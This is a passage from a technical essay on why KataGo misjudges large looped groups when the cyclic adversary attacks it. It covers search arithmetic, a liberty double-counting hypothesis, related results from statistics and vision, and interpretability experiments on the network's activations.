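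Even then, the network still rates the loop as safe, so it evaluates the saving move as slightly wasteful, say at 0.96. As long as the move elsewhere keeps its average of 0.98, the rule sends only about 17 of the first 10,000 playouts through the saving move, and about 73 of the first 100,000. KataGo explores the move elsewhere far more than any other, so it plays that move and loses the loop.

The network's value for the saving move is roughly right in this example, since KataGo really is winning after it. The other move's value is wrong, and it falls only when the search beneath that move reaches positions that KataGo evaluates as lost. If a share f of those playouts end in such positions, the average becomes 0.98 − 1.98f. The search can therefore correct the error with fairly little evidence, because a share of just over 1% brings the average below 0.96, and the saving move then quickly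 gets more playouts.

That evidence is hard to get. Attacking a safe group wastes time, so a network that rates the loop as safe also gives low probabilities to White's attacking moves. The search therefore neglects them, as it neglected the saving move. Black's replies delay the correction further. None of them can still save the loop, but the network rates the position after each one as winning. When the search finds that one reply fails, it turns to another that the network also wrongly rates as winning. It may have to try many replies before the average drops.

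This means that each extra move before the capture greatly increases the number of playouts needed to find it. If White needed three quiet attacking moves and each received 1% of the playouts at its turn, only one playout in a million would follow all three. In practice the search needs fewer playouts than this suggests, because it gives a line more of them once that line starts to produce good results, but a few more moves can still defeat a much larger search.

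Wu had met a related problem when he designed KataGo's training. Self-play searches add random noise to the policy at the position where the search begins, so that they sometimes try unexpected moves. A good move found this way could look bad at first and never be tried again. Once KataGo's self-play has tried a move from that position, it therefore guarantees the move at least √(2P(c)N) playouts, where P(c) is the policy's probability for the move and N is the total number of playouts so far. In the example, the saving move would be guaranteed four playouts out of 1,600, once the search had tried it. Four playouts would do little here, because the search overrates the rival move rather than underrating the saving move.

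### What happens with more search

KataGo wins more often against the cyclic adversary when it searches more, but better judgment may not be the only reason. Wang and colleagues point out that more search makes the adversary's simplified model of KataGo less accurate. An older version of the adversary won all its test games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but not when it used the simplified model. When KataGo searches more, it also differs more from the opponents that the adversary trained against. It might also form fewer loops without judging them any better.

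To avoid these complications, Pelrine took ten fixed positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each was KataGo's last chance to win with correct play by both sides. He chose the positions by hand and preferred ones with clearly right and clearly wrong moves, because in many positions a player can put off the outcome with a threat that the opponent has to answer. The team then gave KataGo more visits and checked which move it ranked first. They did the same for six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the last chance:

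| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Ten positions: inconclusive | Ten positions: wrong | Six short traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The zeros at 1,600 visits are expected, because the positions were chosen from games KataGo had lost at that setting. The improvement from there is evidence that search helps, but reaching eight correct answers took about 300 times as many visits. The ten positions were also hand-picked, and even in a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The traps were fairly easy too, because the adversary that set them was an older version that had never trained against more than 256 visits.

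In the six short traps, KataGo chose a losing move even though its network probably received the correct liberty count. If the three-move gap counts both players' moves, as move numbers in Go do, White needs only two more moves to capture. The loop will then normally have at most two or three liberties, few enough for KataGo's input grids to mark them. In the one trap that KataGo didn't solve with 500,000 visits, it also failed with a million but found the right move with 2.5 million.

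The fully trained adversary sets longer traps. Pelrine compared 25 games that the older adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 that the fully trained one won against KataGo at ten million. The samples were random, except that he replaced one game with an unusually complicated triple ko. For each game, he counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself, using the fastest route but including any delaying moves KataGo actually played. The average was 6.36 moves in the first set and 8.36 in the second, with standard deviations of 2.87 and 2.69. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014), though its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. Six games in the first set had a gap of three moves, while none in the second had a gap below five.

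Both the adversary and the victim change in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the adversary's extra training. The comparison also includes only games that the adversary won. Shorter traps are more likely to fail against a deep search, which would raise the average length of the successful ones. Wang and colleagues think this effect must be modest, because the adversary won about three quarters of its games in that setting. Either way, the traps that beat a deep search are longer, as we would expect from the arithmetic of the search.

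Win rates can also overstate how much deep search helps KataGo. With a million visits per move, KataGo still lost 41 of 50 games to the adversary. Pelrine found that in five of KataGo's nine wins, the adversary had reached a forced win but then let KataGo's loop escape. KataGo therefore got into a lost position in 46 of the 50 games. In all five missed wins, the adversary found the right move when it simulated more of KataGo's search. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of the positions, while the hardest needed 100,000.

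The most extreme test used five positions from random games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Pelrine again identified the last chance to win, and the team gave KataGo one billion visits to find it. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. Wang and colleagues estimate that one billion visits is around 100 times the search used in typical computer tournaments.

This test shows that KataGo still misjudges some loops after a search far beyond anything practical, even though a human can often see the saving move at a glance. It doesn't show that KataGo would lose every game with a billion visits per move. The five positions came from games in which a million visits had already failed, so they were harder than average, and KataGo with a billion visits might have chosen different moves earlier and never reached them. Even for positions of this kind, five failures out of five are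 compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 48%.

Tseng and colleagues later measured how much search helps newer networks, including KataGo versions that had trained on some loop positions. By their proposed standard, extra search should raise KataGo's win rate against an adversary about as fast as it does against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Against the strongest cyclic adversaries, the win rate rose more slowly, so KataGo needed more search to beat a weak player than to beat a copy of itself.

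Not every cyclic attack works this well against deeper search. Against a network that the team had repeatedly trained to resist loops, one adversary won 81% of games when its victim used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. By contrast, the adversary that the team trained against KataGo's May 2024 network won 75% at 4,096 visits and still won 56% at 65,536. All three had trained only against victims using up to 512 visits, so practice against deep search can't explain the difference. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an adversary's amount of training or starting network may matter, but they found exceptions and couldn't predict which attacks would keep working as search deepened.

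## The double-counting explanation: a liberty count that works on branching chains and fails on loops

KataGo's evaluation becomes correct when an enemy stone cuts the loop, even if the liberty counts and the rest of the fight stay the same. An explanation therefore has to identify a calculation that goes wrong only when a group forms a loop. Wu proposes that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. This gives the right count when the group has ends, but in a loop the totals keep travelling round. The network then counts the same liberties two, three or four times, so it evaluates a group on the verge of capture as strong.

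### A count that needs only neighbours

A 3×3 convolution moves information one point at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. A network built from these convolutions could easily learn to use some of its channels for running totals of liberties, one for each direction along a chain. In Wu's example, a stone has one liberty of its own, directly to the north. The network adds this liberty to the total arriving from each side, so a total of 3 from the east becomes 4 going west, and a total of 1 from the west becomes 2 going east. It sends no total to points occupied by enemy stones.

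The same rule can be written as a formula. If l(i) is the number of empty points next to stone i, the message from i to a neighbouring stone j of the same chain is

$$m(i \to j) = l(i) + \sum_{k \neq j} m(k \to i)$$

where k runs over the other stones of the chain that touch i. All messages start at zero, and each round computes new messages from those of the round before. The count at stone i is l(i) plus all the messages arriving there. Leaving out j stops a total from bouncing straight back to the stone it came from.

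In a row of five stones on an open board, the two end stones have three liberties each and the other three have two each. At the middle stone, the count is 2 before any messages arrive, 6 after one round and 12 after two. After four rounds it is 12 at every stone, and further rounds change nothing, because there are no stones beyond the ends to pass anything on. Twelve is correct, since the row has five liberties above it, five below and one at each end. The rule also works on branching chains as long as there is only one route between any two stones, because each stone's liberties then reach every other stone exactly once.

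A ring has two routes between any two stones. In this example, Black's 16 stones form the border of a five-by-five square, with White stones inside and outside it. The outer White stones connect to safe positions.

```
closed ring            ring cut at one corner

O O O . O O O          O O O . O O O
O X X X X X O          O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O          O X O O O X O
. X O . O X .          . X O . O X .
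O X O O O X O          O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O          O O X X X X O
O O O . O O O          O O O . O O O
```

The ring has four liberties, one outside the middle of each side. The empty point in the centre touches only White stones, so it doesn't count. (In a game, Black would play there and capture the eight inner stones, so the position is useful only for counting.) These are the counts at the Black stone in the middle of the top side:

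| Rounds | Closed ring | Cut ring | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 21 | 4 | 4 |

After four rounds, the liberties on the left and right sides have arrived. After eight, the liberty at the bottom arrives from both directions and is counted twice, so the total jumps from 3 to 5, skipping the correct count of 4. By round 12, the left and right liberties have also arrived by the longer route, and by round 16 the stone's own liberty has come back from both directions. The total then keeps growing by two every four rounds. On the cut ring, totals stop at the two stones beside the cut, and the count settles at 4 everywhere within 13 rounds. The White stone at the corner removes the second route without changing the number of liberties or the rule.

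For a ring of n stones with L liberties spread evenly around it, the count after t rounds is roughly (2t + 1)L/n. This exceeds L once t passes half of n, so the liberties of a 40-stone loop would be overcounted after about 20 rounds. Latest has 80 convolutions in its 40 blocks, which is enough for totals to travel all the way around a loop of that size.

This arithmetic only illustrates double counting, and the figure of 21 is not a prediction of any number inside KataGo. The network can't simply repeat one rule 40 times, because each layer has its own weights, which training adjusts separately. Some layers may pass totals along while others do something else.

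The bare rule is also too crude to be what KataGo uses. It counts eight liberties instead of seven for three stones bent at a right angle. Four stones in a square have eight liberties, but they form a tiny loop, and after two rounds the count at each stone is already 10. Such shapes occur in almost every game, so a network that misjudged them would play badly. KataGo must therefore have learned corrections for small shapes, and Wu hypothesizes that these don't extend to large ones.

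### What a correct count has to remember

Flood fill is the usual way to count liberties correctly. The program starts at any stone of the chain, marks it and puts it on a list. It then repeatedly takes a stone off the list and checks the adjacent points. It marks each unmarked empty point and adds one to the count, and it marks each unmarked stone of the same colour and puts it on the list. The count is complete when the list is empty. On the closed ring, the program processes each of the 16 stones once, counts four liberties and stops, because the marks keep it from processing a stone or counting a liberty twice.

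The marks are the extra memory. A full-size board has 361 points, so the program needs 361 yes-or-no marks for the chain it is counting, plus a list of stones still to visit. Ordinary code can do this easily, but a convolutional network has to deal with every chain at once and has no central list to consult.

The network could avoid double-counting by passing on the liberties themselves instead of a total. Each message would be a set of points, and each stone would merge the sets it receives. A liberty that arrives a second time would already be in the set, so it would add nothing. But the simplest version needs 361 marks at every point of the board, and Latest has 256 channels for everything it computes. The comparison is rough, since one channel can hold more than a yes or a no, but it shows how much more space a set takes up than a running total.

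Another method would choose one stone as a root, link every other stone to a neighbour nearer the root, and pass totals only along those links. That removes the second route, so the simple count works again. On a loop of 40 stones, it would take about 20 steps to spread the choice of root, 20 to gather the total and 20 to send it back out. Latest has enough layers for that, but most of them would have to carry out parts of a single procedure that is useless until every part is in place.

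Wu had thought about how to help networks with large groups well before the attack. *Neural nets for Go* (Wu, 2017), a message to a mailing list, discusses chain pooling, an idea he had found online. Some early layers would take a channel's maximum over all the stones in a solidly connected chain and give that value to every stone in the chain. Wu suggested that a sum might also be useful. He thought that, at best, pooling would help a network judge large groups and long capturing races by spreading information about liberties and eyes faster than a series of local convolutions does. He also warned that the idea might be worthless, and he didn't know how well it would run on a GPU.

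Chain pooling would handle loops as a side effect, because it adds up each stone's contribution once, whatever the shape of the chain. Points that touch two stones would still need a correction. Chain pooling would not directly handle a group made of several chains, but Wu speculated that the network might learn which looser connections to pool across. The KataGo design Wu published in 2019 has no chain pooling.

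### Why training would settle for the cheaper count

The simple count needs less memory than the correct one, and Wu argues that training puts almost no pressure on the network to replace it. If he is right that vulnerable loops occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, the simple count is good enough for the rest. A method that handles loops would take up more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, but would improve play only slightly.

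A flaw that loses whole games can add very little to the average error that training reduces. Suppose a dangerous loop appears in one game in a thousand, which is Wu's upper limit. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the loop stays on the board for a third of that game and that the network gives the eventual winner only a 1% chance during that time. The cross-entropy error is then 4.6 in one position out of 3,000, which adds about 0.0015 to the average. Raising the winner's predicted chance from 70% to 70.1% in all the other positions would lower the average by nearly as much as eliminating that error.

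The network's training games include some loops. If 0.1% of the 56.6 million games used to train Latest contained one, that would be more than 50,000 games. Loops are therefore scarce only relative to everything else the network has to learn, which matters because it has to learn all of it with the same limited set of weights.

Even these games don't always penalise the simple count, because some loops that look fragile are alive. A false eye is an empty point that resembles an eye, but some of the stones around it have no other connection to the group. The opponent can threaten to capture those stones and force the owner to fill the point. But on a loop, the same stones may also connect to the group around the other side. Two false eyes can then be enough to live, which is how the two-headed dragon survives. A network that overcounts the eyes or liberties of such a group still correctly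 judges it to be alive, so training doesn't correct the overcount.

Wu expects the network to have no trouble with small rings. A few layers can recognise the ring around a single-point eye as a pattern, without passing totals around it, and the network has plenty of examples to learn from. It has to recognise such rings anyway to tell whether a group has two eyes. Recognising small rings as patterns would also explain how KataGo avoids the error on everyday clumps of stones.

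A change to KataGo's training gave Wu some indirect support. From mid-December 2022, a small share of self-play games started from positions that already contained large loops. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions. Wu inferred that such loops must previously have been far rarer than the share he had added, or the network would have learned from them already. He gave that share as a few tenths of a percent, while Wang and colleagues put it at 0.08%. If the lower figure is right, the inference holds only if loops arose naturally much less often than Wu's upper limit of 0.1%. Alternatively, the network may have learned more from each added game because people had picked the starting positions to show the attack under way.

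Wu said he was more than 70% confident in a loose version of the explanation, in which a convolutional network and a shortage of examples together account for most of the problem, even if the details are wrong or something subtler is also going on. He may well have been less confident that KataGo literally passes liberty totals along chains. He later described the simple count and the correct one as rival concepts that normal play hardly distinguishes, but added that he had no explicit evidence that the network had learned the simple one.

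### Miscounted liberties or misjudged safety

The LessWrong commenter who prompted Wu's account of his edited positions felt that a miscount "can't be the whole story", but had no better theory. The commenter had objected that KataGo succeeds on other problems with interior liberties. Wu replied that this success supported his view, because it pointed to the loop as the source of the problem.

The reply is convincing about what triggers the error, but it doesn't show what the trigger disrupts. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested that KataGo treats the stones inside the loop as dead. If so, it would overlook the danger from liberties that those stones occupy. Wu's edits rule out enclosure alone as the cause, but a network might have learned that whatever lies inside a closed wall of stones belongs to the wall's owner. That rule would also fail on closed loops and work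 again when someone cuts them, without any counting.

A more serious difficulty is that KataGo's inputs include correct liberty counts for chains with up to three liberties. Before the attack, Wu had said that networks have trouble counting the liberties of large, sprawling groups but not small ones, and that as far as he could tell, their blind spots for liberty shortages "go away entirely" if they receive the counts as input. KataGo receives these counts and still misses the capture of large loops. In Pelrine's six short traps, the network probably had the correct number when KataGo made its losing move. A miscount alone can't explain those mistakes unless the network's own total overrides the one in its input.

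That is possible because the supplied marks and the running total agree on ordinary chains, so training never favors one over the other. On a large loop, the marks may show two liberties while the total shows a dozen, and almost nothing in KataGo's training would teach it which to use. The marks also describe individual chains, not groups. If a loop consists of four chains that the opponent can't separate, the input gives each chain's liberties but not the number of moves needed to capture the group, so the network still has to combine the information itself. In the longer traps, the loop often has more than three liberties when the last chance to save it passes. The input grids don't mark it at that point, so an ordinary miscount could be to blame.

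A network also has a reason not to treat two liberties as a warning, since a group with two eyes and no other liberties is permanently safe. Wu's hypothesis covers this case if the running total counts eyes as well as liberties. If a loop has one eye and the total reaches a stone from both directions, the network counts two eyes and rates the group as alive. The input marking the group as having two liberties doesn't contradict that rating.

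Wu advised researchers to look for this error in eyes first. His tests of several networks suggested that they misjudge eyes on loops in the same way as liberties, and he expected the effect to be easier to isolate with eyes. In the training data, a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive, whatever surrounds it, so an overcount of eyes should reliably produce a confident prediction of life. Different networks might respond differently to an impossibly high liberty count, because a group with no eyes can have many liberties and still be dead. If all the groups around it have two eyes, it will lose every race. However, the eye explanation requires the loop to contain at least one eye, or something the network counts as part of one, and it isn't clear that every loop in the adversary's games does.

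KataGo's confidence often collapses just one move before the capture, which fits the eye version well. That is when the input marking the group as having one liberty would normally appear. A group with two eyes can never be in atari, so this mark is the first input that directly contradicts a reading of the loop as having two eyes. But any other explanation predicts much the same timing, because even a very short search can find a capture one move away.

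The adversary's earlier successes suggest that KataGo has a wider problem with judging whether groups are safe. Double counting around a loop can't explain the adversary's wins midway through training, because most of the large groups it captured then were not loops. KataGo also had the correct liberty counts in those games, at least for the final moves. Its network must weigh liberties, eyes, kos and connections together, and that judgment can evidently fail in large groups for several reasons. The error survives much more search when the group is a loop.

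Simple double counting always makes a group look too strong, but this is compatible with KataGo being either too optimistic or too pessimistic about the game. If KataGo overrates its own loop, it evaluates a losing position as winning, while if it overrates the opponent's loop, it treats the group as hard or impossible to kill and underrates its own position. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* described KataGo starting a complicated ko fight, or playing elsewhere, when it could have killed the adversary's large circular group. Another replied that errors on a badly learned concept usually go both ways, as they do with ladders, and that KataGo may take a win for a loss as well as a loss for a win. A loop that KataGo consistently rates as weaker than it is would be harder for the hypothesis to explain. Two-headed dragons are a natural place to look for one, since a network that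 recognises false eyes by their local shape might classify eyes as false when the loop has made them real.

The evidence favours some tally that a closed loop inflates, but it doesn't show whether the tally is of liberties, eyes or a vaguer sense of strength. Short-range convolutions may not be essential to the error, because *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an engine built on a transformer, a network that can connect distant points directly, is also vulnerable. A useful experiment would evaluate matched positions with the liberty marks erased or replaced by false values. If KataGo's confidence in the loop hardly changed, that would indicate that the network had the right number but gave it little weight.

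### The same difficulty in other fields

Double counting around loops is a familiar problem in statistics. Judea Pearl developed belief propagation in the 1980s to combine evidence across a network of linked variables. Each variable sends each neighbour a message based on its own evidence and the messages from all its other neighbours. In logarithms, combining evidence means adding, so the rule has almost the same form as the liberty count above, which also leaves out whatever came from the recipient. The method is exact when the network is a tree, but when there are loops, evidence can return to its source and be counted again as if it were new. For example, a clue that doubles the odds of a hypothesis multiplies them by eight if it is counted three times.

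Engineers still use belief propagation on networks with loops, for example to decode error-correcting codes, because the results are often good. A rule that is wrong in principle on loops can perform very well if harmful loops are rare enough. This makes Wu's account more plausible, since KataGo could be this strong and still have such a rule, but it doesn't show that KataGo learned one.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied networks with a single layer of detectors, each of which covers only a small patch of a picture. The network adds up the detectors' weighted signals and compares the sum with a threshold. They proved that no such network can always determine whether a figure is in one piece.

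Four long parallel lines are enough to show why. At each end, short caps join the lines in pairs. Cap style A joins the first line to the second and the third to the fourth. Style B joins the first to the fourth and the second to the third. If the two ends have different styles, the figure is one closed curve. If they have the same style, it is two separate curves. Since no detector sees both ends, changing the caps at one end alters the sum S by the same amount whatever the other end looks like, and so

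$$S(BB) = S(AB) + S(BA) - S(AA)$$

To be right, the network must score AB and BA above the threshold and AA below it. The equation then implies that BB also scores above the threshold, so the network wrongly classifies two curves as one.

This proof doesn't apply to KataGo, because its many layers can carry information from one end of the board to the other. But the proof shows why a closed loop is hard to detect. Every small part of a large loop looks like part of an ordinary chain, so only a calculation that links distant parts can distinguish the two. The remaining question is whether a network capable of such a calculation learns it in training.

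*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih et al., 2021) tested this with a task close to flood fill. The network receives an image of a single closed curve that never touches itself and has to label each pixel off the curve as inside or outside. It can't work out a pixel's label from a small patch of the image around it. It also can't memorise the curves, because a 32 by 32 pixel image allows more than 10⁴⁷ of them.

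Villalobos and colleagues first proved that fairly small networks can solve the task for any curve. One of their constructions uses a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly. It starts by marking the border of the image as outside. In each step, it spreads the mark to neighbouring pixels and then erases it wherever it has reached the curve. When the mark stops spreading, it covers all the outside pixels and no others. A single 3×3 filter is enough for an image of any size.

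This method needs no record of visited pixels, because marking a pixel as outside twice does no harm. A local network could use the same kind of spreading to find which stones belong to one chain, even if they form a loop, but still miscount the chain's liberties by adding the same liberty twice. The two problems are related, but KataGo's is harder in this respect.

Villalobos and colleagues then tested what networks learn from examples. They generated three families of curves on images of 42 by 42 pixels, with 95,000 training images for each, and trained several thousand networks per family. Several designs came close to 100% accuracy on new curves from the family they had trained on. But networks trained on two of the families together failed on the third, even though they fitted their training data almost perfectly. They had learned features of the training curves instead of the general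 rule, which their designs could represent.

KataGo's behavior looks much the same, with near-perfect results on shapes that are common in training and large errors on a shape that is rare there. The experiment is good evidence that a network with ample capacity can fail this way. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism in KataGo, which learns from game outcomes and has to judge far more than whether a point is inside a boundary.

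In the experiments, recurrent networks trained on small images did learn a solution that worked on almost any curve of any size. Small images need few steps, which makes training easier, and the network can repeat the step it has learned as many times as a larger image requires. KataGo also trains on small boards, down to nine by nine. But its layers don't share weights, so a counting step learned in one layer isn't automatically available in the next, and the number of layers is fixed however long the loop is.

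## What the network's internal activations show

Wang and colleagues looked for where in its network KataGo misjudges loops. On a full-size board, the 256 channels of each layer hold about 92,000 numbers, called activations. The researchers compared these activations between boards with and without a closed loop, and between networks from before and after KataGo's developers added looped positions to its training. Two channels a little past the middle of the network stood out in both comparisons. These channels may only reflect the result of the mistake, and the study does not show that KataGo counts a liberty twice.

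### Recordings from nine networks

The team recorded activations at 42 places: the input layer, each of the 40 blocks (numbered layers 2 to 41) and the end of the trunk. The trunk is the shared part of the network that feeds all its outputs. KataGo ran without search, so each recording comes from a single pass through the network.

The recordings cover nine networks from one training run: Latest, the four before it and the four after it, each roughly a quarter of a billion training steps from the next. Only the last two, cp559 and cp580, had trained on looped positions. A network's activations drift as training goes on, even if the training data stay the same. The earliest network is about 1.02 billion steps before Latest and cp580 is about as far after it, so if drift alone changed the activations, these two should differ from Latest by roughly similar amounts.

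All nine networks evaluated the same looped board, taken from a real game. To summarise each layer, Wang and colleagues used two main measures. If a is an activation in the network under comparison, b is the matching activation in Latest, c is the channel and p the point on the board, they are

$$D = \frac{\max_{c,p}\,|a_{c,p}-b_{c,p}|}{\max_{c,p}\,|b_{c,p}|} \qquad\qquad \bar D = \frac{\max_{c}\,|\bar a_c-\bar b_c|}{\max_{c}\,|\bar b_c|}$$

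where a bar over a or b means the average over all points of the board. D is the largest single difference in the layer, divided by Latest's largest activation there. The division is necessary because activations grow from layer to layer, so later layers would otherwise show bigger differences even if the networks disagreed by the same proportion throughout.

A single unusual activation at one point can produce a large D. The averaged version is less sensitive to such outliers and mainly picks out changes that extend across the board. Changing one of a channel's 361 activations by 36 moves the channel's average by only about 0.1, while changing all of them by 1 moves it by 1.

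### Where retraining changed the network

By the first measure, the networks hardly differ up to about layer 11. After that, cp580 gradually diverges from the others, and the gap becomes pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. By the averaged measure, the networks look alike up to layer 21, and then both retrained networks separate from the rest.

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on loops may have little effect on the early layers, and that the misjudgment therefore happens later, perhaps around layer 21. The second conclusion is weaker because a network can correct an error without changing the layers that produce it. The early layers of cp580 might still pass on an inflated count that a later layer has learned to correct. Both measures also give more weight to large activations, so they could miss a small but important change in the early layers.

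The depth at which the networks diverge fits double counting, but only loosely. The simple running total overcounts the liberties of a 40-stone loop after about 20 rounds of messages. Twenty convolutions take ten blocks, which end at layer 11. But any calculation that distinguishes a closed loop from an open one must combine information from all the way around, which requires the same depth whether or not the network is counting anything.

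The comparison also lacks a control, since it uses only a looped board. New training data can change how a network evaluates ordinary positions too. Running the same nine networks on the broken version of the board would show how much of the divergence is specific to loops.

### Two channels at layer 26

To find out which channels were responsible, the team plotted every activation in each layer. Two or three channels at layer 26 differed between Latest and cp580 across the entire board, most clearly the ones they labelled M4 and K15. Layer 25 showed nothing similar. A few channels in the earliest layers also differed across the whole board, but only slightly.

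The team then kept the network fixed and changed the board. They ran Latest on the four matched pairs of positions, three of which differ in whether the loop is closed:

| What changes | State of the group | M4 and K15 at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest to cp580, same looped board | Dead | Strong difference |
| Loop closed or broken, real game | Dead | Strong difference |
| Loop closed or broken, hand-built board | Dead | Strong difference, opposite sign |
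| Loop closed or still open, board adapted from an adversary game | Alive | Visible but fainter |
| Irrelevant stone, loop broken on both boards | Not at issue | Nothing unusual |

The opposite sign on the hand-built board isn't a contradiction, because the sign of these activations depends on which player is to move.

Two channels picked at random from 256 would match another random pair only once in 32,640 tries, so the same channels are very unlikely to have stood out by chance. However, some channels may vary more than others and come near the top of any comparison, which would make a match much more likely. The control pair is evidence against that, but there is only one. Retraining also shifts the two channels in much the same way as breaking the loop does. So in these channels at least, cp580 responds to the looped board somewhat as Latest responds to the broken one.

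### A forecast of the winner would look the same

M4 and K15 change across the whole board, including at points far from the loop. This suggests that they represent something about the whole game, such as who is winning or by how much, rather than a running count of the loop's liberties, which would probably change mainly at the loop's own stones.

A channel holding such a forecast would explain every row of the table. When the looped group is dead, many KataGo networks evaluate the closed and broken boards very differently, so the forecast should change a lot. When the group is alive, KataGo is winning on both boards, so the forecast should change little. Wang and colleagues give a similar reason for the faint response: the group is alive regardless of the illusion that the loop creates. In the control pair, the forecast should not change. It should differ between Latest and cp580 because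 cp580 evaluates some looped positions more accurately. If the network makes the forecast from the point of view of the player to move, the forecast's sign should depend on whose turn it is.

Leela Zero is an earlier example of a network that spreads this kind of information over the board. According to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, it stores its estimate of who is winning in two checkerboard patterns, one for evidence in favour of the player to move and one for evidence against. It also uses the top edge of the board to record how good passing would be.

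KataGo could spread a forecast more directly, because global pooling adds the same amount to every point of a channel. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that he added pooling partly so that the network's choice between aggressive and cautious moves could depend on who is ahead. If layer 26 contains pooling, that would explain why the difference appears so abruptly after layer 25. The changes Wang and colleagues report come near layers 11, 16, 21 and 26, which could reflect pooling at every fifth block. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check in KataGo's published networks.

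Testing an ordinary capturing race, with no loop, in which removing one liberty changes the winner would help separate the two readings. If M4 and K15 respond to that change as strongly as they respond to a loop, they track the expected result. If they don't respond, they are related to loops in particular. The existing control pair can't distinguish these possibilities because neither the loop nor the winner changes in it.

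Wang and colleagues say that the two channels may not be the root cause, only the part of the network that the problem affects most, because layer 26 comes after the layers where the retrained networks first diverge. They recommend studying layer 26 further and perhaps intervening there to make KataGo more robust. But editing the channels would help little if they only carry a forecast. Making KataGo more pessimistic at that layer would also affect positions that it already evaluates correctly, unless another part of the network identified the loops.

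### Swapping activations between boards

Recordings can show that a channel changes when the loop closes, but not that KataGo's evaluation depends on that change. Researchers can test that dependence with activation patching, which means running the network on one board, replacing some of its activations with those from another board, and seeing how the output changes.

Haoxing Du, who wrote the Leela Zero study, used it on ladders. Du made 50 pairs of boards with and without a ladder breaker, a stone in the ladder's path that saves the defender. On average (taking the mean of the logarithms), Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it and measured

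$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

An effect of 0% means that the copied activations make no difference, and 100% means that they make as much difference as the breaker itself. Copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, lowering the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%. Channel 118 contains just 1,805 numbers across those five layers, yet it accounts for most of the network's evaluation of the ladder. KataGo's early layers may therefore be important even though they show little overall change.

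Channel 118 responds to a potential ladder breaker whether or not there is a ladder for it to break, so it is easy to misread as a ladder detector. In the same experiment, when Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations stayed nearly the same while the network's choice of moves changed completely.

The matched loop positions would suit this method well because the boards are mostly identical. Researchers could run Latest on the looped board, replace M4 and K15 at layer 26 with their values from the broken board, and check whether KataGo's estimate of its winning chances falls to its estimate for the broken board. If it does, the misjudgment passes through these channels, but if the estimate barely changes, they are a side effect.

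The next step would be to trace the error backwards by replacing activations only at the loop's stones, one layer at a time, to find where the faulty information first affects the result. If replacing them at layer 12 corrected the evaluation, while replacing those at the enclosed stones had no effect, that would be evidence against the idea that KataGo treats the enclosed stones as lost because a closed wall surrounds them. It would suggest that the error is in some quantity represented at the loop's own stones, but it wouldn't show whether that quantity is a number of liberties.

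### Reading a count from the activations

A probe could help with that. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the position from a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies linear probes to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a score

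$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where g is the list of activations and w is a list of weights that the probe learns for that answer. The answer with the highest score wins. One example of a suitable concept in the Sokoban paper is the number of empty targets, from one to four.

A similar probe could predict how many liberties a chain has from the activations at one of its stones. Only counts above three would be informative, because KataGo receives the lower ones as input. Researchers would train the probe on ordinary branching chains and test it on loops with four or more liberties, some closed and some cut. If Wu is right that the network passes liberty totals from stone to stone, the probe should overcount the liberties of closed loops but be about right for cut ones.

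Applying a separate probe at each layer would make the test much stricter. If double counting is the cause, the excess should appear only after enough layers for information to travel around the loop, so it should appear in later layers when the loop is longer. There is no obvious reason why a probe that merely reacted to unfamiliar shapes would show this pattern.

Wu has suggested that eyes might give a clearer result than liberties. Probing for eyes could also help separate two of his explanations for the networks' mistake, though he says in the Go Magic interview that people "are not entirely sure" why networks make it. One explanation is that a network may rely on a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, and real otherwise. This rule fails on a two-headed dragon, which lives with two eyes that look false,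 so a network using it would find too few eyes on such a loop. The other explanation is double counting, which would produce too many. KataGo might make both errors in different positions, but a probe for the number of eyes could show which one occurs on a given board.

A powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself from information about the stones. One safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses the well-known case of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes could reconstruct the board from its activations but failed on a randomly initialised version of the network, so the information came from training. The paper adds that interventions are needed to show that a network also uses the information in its predictions.

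If a probe found no liberty count in KataGo's activations, the result would be hard to interpret. In Othello-GPT, linear probes worked well only after researchers labeled each square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. KataGo might likewise track "fighting liberties", as Wu expects, and a probe for the literal number of liberties could miss them.

### What other studies of Go networks have found

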